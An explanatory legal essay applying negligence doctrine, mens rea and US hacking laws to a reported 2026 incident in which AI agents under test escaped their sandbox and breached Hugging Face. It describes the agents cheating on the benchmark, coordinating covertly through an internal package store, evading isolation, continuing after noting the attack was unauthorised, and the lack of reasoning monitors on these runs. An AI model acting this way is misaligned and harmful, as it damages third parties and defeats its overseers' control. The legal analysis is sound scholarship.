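# Harm without hostility: how the law assigns responsibility when an AI system does damage that nobody intended

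## How law treats harm that nobody intended

Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm by paying for it or being punished, often falls on people who meant no harm. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Courts also distinguish accidents from deliberate harm, but in many cases they hold people liable for both. Their reasons for doing so are now relevant to AI agents, which companies have put to work. An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal, and it can do serious damage in the process without any wish to hurt anyone.

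Holmes made the remark while tracing legal procedure back to the blood feud in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of the book. People bought off the feud with a payment, at first by choice and later by compulsion. Because the payment replaced vengeance, it covered roughly what people take vengeance for, which is deliberate injury. The early English claims concern blows, floggings and wounds. Judges only later extended the action of trespass (the old claim for direct injury) to harm that a defendant had foreseen but not intended, and later still to harm the defendant had not foreseen.

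### Four kinds of harm

Some harm is neither malicious nor accidental, as a man's dealings with his neighbour can show. If he tramples the neighbour's flowers out of spite, he aims to do harm. If he cuts down the neighbour's tree because it blocks his view of the sea, the damage is a means to an end. He bears no grudge, and would have been just as satisfied if a gale had brought the tree down. If he burns garden rubbish knowing that the smoke will dirty the neighbour's washing, the damage is a foreseen by-product. It does nothing for him, and he would be pleased if the wind changed. If his mower throws up a stone he hadn't noticed and cracks the neighbour's greenhouse, the damage is an accident, though perhaps a careless one.

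The loss of the tree is instrumental harm, meaning harm done to reach a goal, without any wish to hurt the victim. Harm is a by-product if the plan would still work without it. The tree has to go for there to be a view, but the rubbish would burn even if the washing stayed clean. An AI agent that deleted a stranger's files to make room for its own would do instrumental harm. If it slowed the stranger's computer by sending it thousands of requests, the slowdown would be a by-product.

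Researchers have tried to define this difference, which does not depend on hostility, in a form that fits software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an outcome as intended if it is instrumental in achieving the desired result, which excludes accidental side effects. Lawyers call this direct intent. They also use a wider concept, indirect or oblique intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) defines both in terms that an owner or a prosecutor could use to test an algorithm.

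Hostility also plays little part in tort, the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can sue for compensation or a court order. The Restatement, the main American digest of tort law, treats someone who goes ahead knowing that a consequence is "substantially certain" as if they had desired it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), cites this rule as an example of intention by ascription. Holmes spent much of a later lecture, *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, arguing that civil wrongs described in such words do not require actual wickedness. An old English case that he discussed in *Torts-Trespass and Negligence* shows how little an innocent motive can help. A man mowing his own land cut some of his neighbour's grass by mistake, and the neighbour won, because the man had meant to mow that grass and his error about who owned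 it was no defence.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers use a finer scale for the mental state that a crime requires, which they call *mens rea*. The standard American version is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The drafters used four mental states to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. These provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article.

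Suppose a man lights a fire beside his neighbour's shed and the shed burns down.

- **Purpose.** He acted purposely if burning the shed was his "conscious object". Whether he hated the neighbour or only wanted the view makes no difference.
- **Knowledge.** He acted knowingly if he was after something else but was aware that the shed was practically certain to burn.
- **Recklessness.** He acted recklessly if he consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" to the shed.
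- **Negligence.** He acted negligently if he was unaware of such a risk and should have been aware of it.

For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be a "gross deviation" from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so carelessness that makes someone liable in a civil case may not be enough for a conviction. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, and where a statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. To cover people who avoid finding out, the Code treats someone as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

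Harm that a person causes as an aim or as a means to something else falls under the highest level of fault, because in both cases the person is trying to bring it about. Harm foreseen only as a by-product falls under knowledge or recklessness, depending on how likely it seemed. An accident is negligence at most. None of these levels depends on ill will, so a defendant who truthfully says he had nothing against the victim has not yet answered the charge.

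Strict liability requires none of the four states, so a person can be liable for harm even after taking all reasonable care. Criminal codes use it mainly for minor offenses. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which follow the Model Penal Code closely, murder, felonies and misdemeanors each require one of the four states, but a person can be guilty of a "violation" without any. Tort law uses strict liability more widely. A classic case is the owner of an animal known to be ferocious. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people conduct them with reasonable care.

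### Negligence and the prudent man

Between intentional torts and strict liability lies negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. It is the default form of liability in American tort law, as the legal scholar Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes it. A claimant has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed a duty to take care. American courts ordinarily find one wherever a person's conduct creates a risk of physical harm.
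2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected harm of this general kind.
4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises. Carelessness that hurts nobody gives nobody a claim.

The standard for breach is objective, and students usually first meet it in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case decided in 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's two cottages. Damp or badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and people warned Menlove for five weeks. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the rick down, he said that "he would chance it." He did cut a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The rick caught fire,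 and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not suffer for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this because a standard that followed each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The right measure, he said, was the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Menlove had not lit the fire, but Tindal said he was as much its cause as if he had put a candle to the rick, since everyone knows that badly stacked hay can catch fire.

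Menlove is an odd example of a merely dim defendant. He heard warnings for five weeks and decided to chance it, which looks reckless on the Model Penal Code's scale, and one of the judges suspected that he had his insurance in mind. But the rule that came out of the case did not require Vaughan to prove what Menlove was thinking. This is the most useful feature of negligence for a claimant who faces a large company and an opaque machine.

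The prudent man is a vague standard, however, and a century later an American judge tried to say more exactly how much care he takes, in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor, and soon afterwards six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, who should have been minding her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge lost her cargo of flour and sank.

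Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so lawyers and economists now usually take *PL* to mean how much a precaution would reduce the expected loss. If a safety check costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents $5,000 of loss on average, and a firm that skips it is negligent. If the check cost $10,000, skipping it would not be negligent, and a victim who then suffered the loss would have no negligence claim. Under a negligence rule, victims bear the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all reasonable care.

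Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and put no figures into it. He held only that the *Anna C* should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for his absence. The formula is a way of organising an argument about care, and juries seldom get numbers for all three terms. Causation also affected the damages. A bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so his absence did not reduce what the owner recovered for the collision. He could have stopped the sinking, so the owner recovered only two thirds of that loss.

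The terms of the formula are harder to estimate for AI. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that errors become steadily more expensive to remove as a system improves, so at some level of accuracy the cost of prevention (*B*) exceeds the expected harm (*PL*), and the remaining errors are nobody's fault. A victim may be unable to tell whether a particular error was one of these or the result of poor training. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance. If a patient loses $100,000 and there is a 30 per cent probability that the doctor's failure caused the loss, such a court awards $30,000.

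Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries caused by the foreseeable use of products with defects in their design, manufacture, instructions or warnings. Lawyers call this liability strict, but a design defect claim generally depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch expects most harmful AI outputs to count as design defects.

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a tort that someone else commits in the course of their work. In Holmes's example, a baker's driver runs someone down while delivering hot rolls, and the baker must pay however carefully he chose the driver.

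### Compensation, deterrence and blame

A victim who brings a civil claim usually has to show only that it is more likely true than not, while the state, which brings criminal cases to seek punishment, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. One event can lead to both, with different results. An English judge of the early sixteenth century, whom Holmes quoted, gave the example of a man practising archery. If the man accidentally kills someone, he has committed no felony, but if he accidentally wounds someone, he is still liable for trespass and the wounded person can sue.

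The difference follows from the purpose of each kind of liability. Compensation is meant to make good the victim's loss, and a broken greenhouse costs the same to mend whatever the neighbour intended. If compensation were the only aim, everyone would have to pay for every injury they caused. Holmes thought that a bad rule and held that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". He argued that people cannot avoid acting, that the public gains from their activity, and that moving a loss from one person to another through the courts is expensive. If the aim were only to spread losses, insurance would do it more cheaply. He added that it offends the sense of justice to make someone pay for harm that no prudent person would have foreseen.

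Deterrence is one reason to choose this defendant. Herbosch observes that a company may decline to spend more on safety if the precaution would cost more than the expected claims, and liability can change that decision by raising the expected cost of claims. Liability can deter carelessness as well as malice, since a person who stumbles could have looked where he was going. A conviction, however, marks someone as a wrongdoer, so the distinction Holmes said even a dog makes, between being stumbled over and being kicked, still largely holds there. Courts therefore make the person who stumbled pay when a reasonable person would have looked, and save most of their punishment for those who kicked, or who saw someone lying there and walked on regardless.

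### Why AI agents are awkward

All these rules treat the source of harm as either a person with a mind or a thing without purposes, and AI agents are neither. Weil and colleagues distinguish agents from AI tools by how far they act directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to reach them. Unlike a hammer, an agent can find its own way to a goal, and it may take one that does instrumental harm nobody chose or thought of. In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay (2026) report experimental evidence that agents persist with a goal through repeated failures and develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human performed them.

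Yet current law treats an AI agent as a tool. It is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, be sued or be convicted. Nor is it an agent in the legal sense, meaning a person authorized to act for another, the principal. Some scholars would give AI systems a limited legal personality, but Herbosch notes that legislators would then have to define the system's legal capacity, give it property and find a human to represent it. On that last requirement, Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts before any officeholder does, and it may not have one.

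So responsibility must fall on the developer that built the model, the deployer that put it to work, the user who gave it the task, or some combination of them. Ayres and Balkin would judge these people by objective standards, asking only whether those who designed, maintained and used the AI program behaved reasonably, even where a human wrongdoer would have to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. They argue that the law requires a guilty mind largely to protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. That argument is persuasive for compensation but weaker for punishment, because the defendant would still be a human being, with the usual claim not to be punished for something he neither intended nor knew about.

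Gervais and Nay think existing doctrine can resolve much of the difficulty of finding intent behind an AI system's acts, since courts already infer intent from conduct and convict corporations, which have no minds. But they accept that sometimes no individual can plausibly have intended the precise act. When an agent breaks into another company's computers to finish its task, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in can look entirely deliberate even though nobody at the developer intended it. A claimant who sues under a law that requires intent must find that intent in some person or company, whereas a claimant in negligence need only show that a reasonable developer would have taken more care.

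## The Hugging Face intrusion and the negligence claim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had built the models, was running them and had set their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Victims of later incidents may have to work out which of several companies is responsible for an agent's actions, but here OpenAI is the only candidate. The difficult question is whether ordinary negligence law would have made it pay damages.

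### The intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need, so it ran this one without many of the safeguards its public products have. OpenAI's public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the trouble to a research model that the company did not intend to release. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

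The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they used an internal store of software packages to get round both restrictions. They left each other notes there, asked for help and divided up work, and they also used the store to reach the internet. Agents that were stuck then looked for answers on other companies' services. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported from OpenAI's technical findings. They also broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 secrets stored there.

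The agents were after a test score and were not hostile in the ordinary sense. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The harm was instrumental, like the felling of the neighbour's tree, but here it brought no benefit. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read the test's published paper and code, and expected the grader to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

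One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but continued anyway to get a solution. Another paused over a similar doubt until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. A person who reasoned like the first agent would be at least reckless under the Model Penal Code. But nobody can sue the agent, so a claimant would have to look for fault in what OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before.

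### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage. It repairs the software store and resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
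| 10–13 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible, two days after an alert of its own led staff to the agents. |

The repair in early July wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders who handled that incident did not know that agents had been using the store to talk to one another, or why that mattered, although colleagues had seen the agents do it in May. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

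OpenAI judged these lapses in two slightly different ways on the same day in August. In its technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase that The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called careful. In the accompanying blog post, it used "should have". A claimant's lawyer would much prefer "should have", which comes close to admitting a lack of care, to "could have", which only describes what was possible.

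### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source, but it did not sue, though a non-profit later did in California. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and then posted two requests on 25 July. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they had done, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help people build cyber defences. By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

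Delangue called the event the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. Some security researchers instead blamed human error and thought that OpenAI had failed to isolate its test environment properly. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reasoned that Delangue's description would cost OpenAI more, and that a company whose engineer had misconfigured a sandbox would owe "an apology rather than a fund". In a negligence suit, the misconfigured sandbox would be the costlier description, because it is an ordinary careless mistake of a kind claimants regularly prove. An escape that no reasonable precaution could have prevented would not be negligence. A commentator at the legal site Lawfare noted that OpenAI's first disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence or as a misconfigured sandbox.

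### If Hugging Face had sued

The limits of the duty of care would probably have caused Hugging Face more trouble than anything else in the case. A company owes this duty even to people who have no contract with it, as another article at Lawfare explains. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it, so it is the kind of stranger the duty exists to protect. But the general duty covers harm to people and property, and the law offers much less protection against other losses.

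The argument for breach starts with OpenAI's decision to test a model with offensive skills and reduced safeguards in an environment that failed to contain it. A lawyer writing on Mondaq says this begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI could fairly defend the reduced safeguards, because testers cannot learn what a model is capable of if it refuses every dangerous request. However, such tests can still be monitored. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and ran it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

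In Learned Hand's formula, *B* was therefore the burden of extending an existing precaution. The reduction in risk seems to have been large. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for tests of models this capable. A federal court would not accept that change as proof of earlier negligence, because the rules of evidence protect defendants who make repairs after an accident. The court could consider the change, however, if OpenAI claimed that the precaution had been impractical.

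The warnings strengthen the case for breach. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care. A reasonable company that had hired human testers to attack software in a locked room, and had learned in May and again in June that they were slipping out, would have stopped the test until it knew how. OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that the people who knew in May were not the people who responded in July, because a reasonable company passes such information on.

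The main dispute would be over foreseeability. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. Hugging Face would say that an agent told to break into software might break into someone else's. OpenAI would say that nobody could have expected isolated agents to invent a message board, pool their work, combine several unknown flaws and break into another company's systems for answers they already had. Both descriptions are accurate. Weil and Herbosch, whose work Abungu builds on, think it should be enough that a developer could foresee the general kind of harm, but other scholars warn that judges may reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

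The general description seems better here because OpenAI had built a sandbox, which is meant to stop a program from affecting the outside world. Lawmakers had also seen the danger. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a 2025 California statute requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight. The statute is aimed at far larger disasters than this one, but it makes this category of harm hard to call unimaginable.

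OpenAI's best argument is that the early warnings concerned its own network, whereas Menlove was warned for five weeks about the very fire that followed. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in, but in that time OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse an internal service and reach the internet, not attack another organization. A jury might still find that such an attack was foreseeable. Later defendants will find this argument harder to make, because agents from other laboratories have also broken into real systems. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said that frequent incidents would make such breaches easier to call foreseeable.

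Abungu would go further and relax the test in the claimant's favour. He argues that developers who put performance ahead of interpretability choose to make agents opaque and hard to predict, so they should not escape liability by pleading that the result surprised them. He limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not have helped Hugging Face directly. But his reasoning fits OpenAI's finding that agents had sometimes earned rewards during training after accessing things they were not supposed to reach. The company's own training process may therefore have strengthened a habit that OpenAI did not want.

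### Causation

Hugging Face would also have to show that the intrusion would not have happened if OpenAI had taken proper care. OpenAI has said that the monitoring system it was using in August, after weeks of improvements, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face would need to show that the July version would have done the same. The effect of the decision on 27 June is harder to judge. If staff had stopped the evaluation that day, they might have discovered the message board and understood it, or they might equally have patched the software store, as they did in July, and started again.

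OpenAI might also point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, which Hugging Face has since closed. In most American states a claimant's carelessness reduces the award, but a previously unknown flaw is not in itself evidence of carelessness. OpenAI might also argue that the agents acted on their own. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that another 2025 California statute prohibits defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

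A claimant with less information than Hugging Face would struggle to get this far, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the difficulty is manageable. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying the car's data, she said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A court could arguably make the same inference when an agent enters another company's servers without permission.

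### The trouble with purely financial loss

A claimant who proves duty, breach and causation can still lose because of the type of harm. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property, and American courts seldom award it in negligence. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat lost money while waiting for it. Holmes, by then on the Supreme Court, held that the dock did not have to compensate them, since it had wronged the boat's owner and knew nothing of their contract. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants prepared a careless audit for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's claim.

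Without a limit on negligence liability, one careless act could lead to claims from everyone whose business it disturbed. Courts make exceptions to that limit where the two sides have a contract or another special relationship, or where one side invited the other to rely on something.

Hugging Face's known losses are close to the boundary between property damage and purely financial loss. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists while its staff worked round the clock. This work cost money, but no machine was physically damaged. Hugging Face could have argued that a server taken over by an intruder is damaged property, and that rebuilding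 it is a repair. American courts have disagreed about whether the economic loss rule bars negligence claims after data breaches, so it is uncertain whether this argument would have succeeded.

Recoverable damages would probably have been limited to the cost of the clean-up, and nothing suggests that this came near $100 million. That may be one reason why asking for computing power was more attractive than suing, though Delangue has not said so.

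### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, gives the fullest defence of negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which today's agents run. He describes it as the only tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers. Most scholars of AI liability would replace it, wholly or partly, with product liability, vicarious liability or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan thinks each of these was designed for a particular kind of business and poorly suits a model that can chat, write code and break into computer systems.

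The July intrusion supports his point about scope. The research model behind most of the activity was not for sale and no customer had it, so product liability probably would not have covered the intrusion. Negligence applies to carelessly running a test as readily as to carelessly designing a product. It can also apply when a developer lets someone steal a model or gives a dangerous one to the wrong customer.

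His other main argument is that the developer receives only part of the good its model does. A model that finds flaws in software helps everyone whose software is then repaired, and most of them pay the developer nothing. If the developer still had to pay for all the harm the model did, it might restrict the model too much. Hugging Face ran into this kind of restriction while investigating the break-in. Its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines. A liability rule that gave developers reason to block more requests would have made the victim's investigation harder.

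Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is inadequate as it stands. He calls the gap left by the economic loss rule a "remedial black hole", and imagines a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the markets, and a listener buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trainer owes the listener nothing, even if he was careless with the cage. Existing doctrine treats a developer whose carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer the same way, although hardly anyone would think the two cases alike.

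A general duty to avoid causing financial loss would be far too broad, and even a duty not to enable fraud would cover a programming teacher whose pupil later committed fraud. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He argues that this is fair because many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour.

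A court would have to stretch the word "release" to cover a model that got out of a test, but Ramakrishnan elsewhere mentions developers who lose control of a model alongside those who release one, and the reason for the duty applies equally to both. Under that reading, Hugging Face would only need to show that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a crime or an intentional tort, and that OpenAI had been careless in letting it happen. It would no longer need to show that its servers were damaged property.

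He would also let a jury infer a lack of care from a model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. This resembles Lior's point about the red light. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

### What care can and cannot do

A common complaint about negligence is that nobody knows what counts as reasonable care in building or testing a frontier model. AI developers have almost no past cases to learn from, while doctors and drivers have generations of them. The uncertainty matters because, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues, the direction of American innovation depends heavily on where liability falls.

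Courts have decided negligence cases without an agreed standard before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs of the time carried none, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. Judges can find evidence of reasonable practice in voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in the safety plans that California makes large developers publish. In OpenAI's case, they could also look at the precautions it was taking elsewhere in the company. The lack of an agreed standard is a bigger problem for claims about training, because it is much harder to say how a reasonable developer would have rewarded its models than to say that someone should have looked into the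 alert on 27 June.

Hawthorne, a lawyer at the firm Carter Ledyard, raises a more basic objection in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The July intrusion is a weak example, because OpenAI did not use precautions that it already had and that, by its own account, would probably have made a difference. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits also partly answers the objection, since a developer that had to pay for every accident might withhold models that do more good than harm.

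But neither reply helps the victim of a careful developer. Suppose an evaluation without safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an intrusion, and good safeguards reduce that to 0.1 per cent. A developer that runs a thousand well-guarded evaluations should still expect about one intrusion. Under negligence, the company that suffered it would have to bear the loss. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, which would make the developer liable even without fault.

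## The California lawsuit over the intrusion and laws that require intent

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI's company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, although the agents had never accessed its systems. Hugging Face did not sue. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought it was the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. LASST relies heavily on California's computer crime law, which applies to people who act "knowingly". Because nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, much of the case depends on whose knowledge counts.

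### The complaint

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Wired that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A bystander can't normally sue over someone else's loss. California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, allows civil suits only by the owner or lessee of the computers or data. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base a claim of "unlawful" practices on a violation of almost any other law, and LASST bases its claim on section 502. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused that access, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful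 code such as a virus.

A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 2023, when it let a doctors' association proceed against an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. The court did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit itself, so OpenAI may well question whether LASST's briefings were preparation for its suit.

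LASST wants a court order and its legal fees. It seeks no damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer private plaintiffs. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. Whitmer hopes it would make the whole industry change how it develops models. But the order, like the statute, would require knowledge, so if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI knew, the company could say it had obeyed.

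LASST also claims that it is unfair in itself for OpenAI to leave other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This claim does not depend on section 502, the computer crime law. A practice can be unfair even if nobody knew it would lead to a break-in, so LASST could lose under section 502 and still get a court order. Winning on unfairness would not settle whether OpenAI had violated section 502.

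OpenAI called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

### What the hacking laws require

Hugging Face would have had a good reason to use a hacking statute, because a court hearing a negligence claim might have treated its clean-up costs as purely financial loss and refused to award them. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation to sue, and it counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as loss. However, the claimant has to prove a more demanding mental state than negligence.

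| Offence | Mental state about the access | Mental state about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| California: unauthorised access | Knowing | None required |
| Federal: access to obtain information | Intentional | None required |
| Federal: access causing reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Federal: sending damaging code | None, but the sender must knowingly transmit the code | Intentional |

In 1986, Congress changed the federal access requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to spare people who blundered into someone else's files. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score, but the break-in served no purpose for OpenAI's staff, who could at most have foreseen it as a by-product. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is practically certain of a by-product acts knowingly but not purposely. A manager who felt sure that the agents would break into other people's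 computers and ran the test anyway could therefore fall under California's "knowingly" wording, but might not fall under the federal wording.

Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr think the federal recklessness clause might apply to OpenAI. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) describe a company that disables safeguards, tells a capable model to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the internet. A prosecutor could argue that this company recklessly disregarded a known risk. The company's conduct could be reckless, but the clause applies that standard only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

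The precedents they cite have the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to get into computers without authorisation, and the law did not require him to have intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' vehicles, and only the damage was unintended. OpenAI, by contrast, did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

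*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that federal prosecutors must also be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had brought charges over the intrusion by 13 October.

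Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the intrusion, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the substitution also supplies the missing element of intent, because an employee has a mind that the law recognises. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has warned that when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, nobody may be liable.

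### Whose knowledge counts

LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

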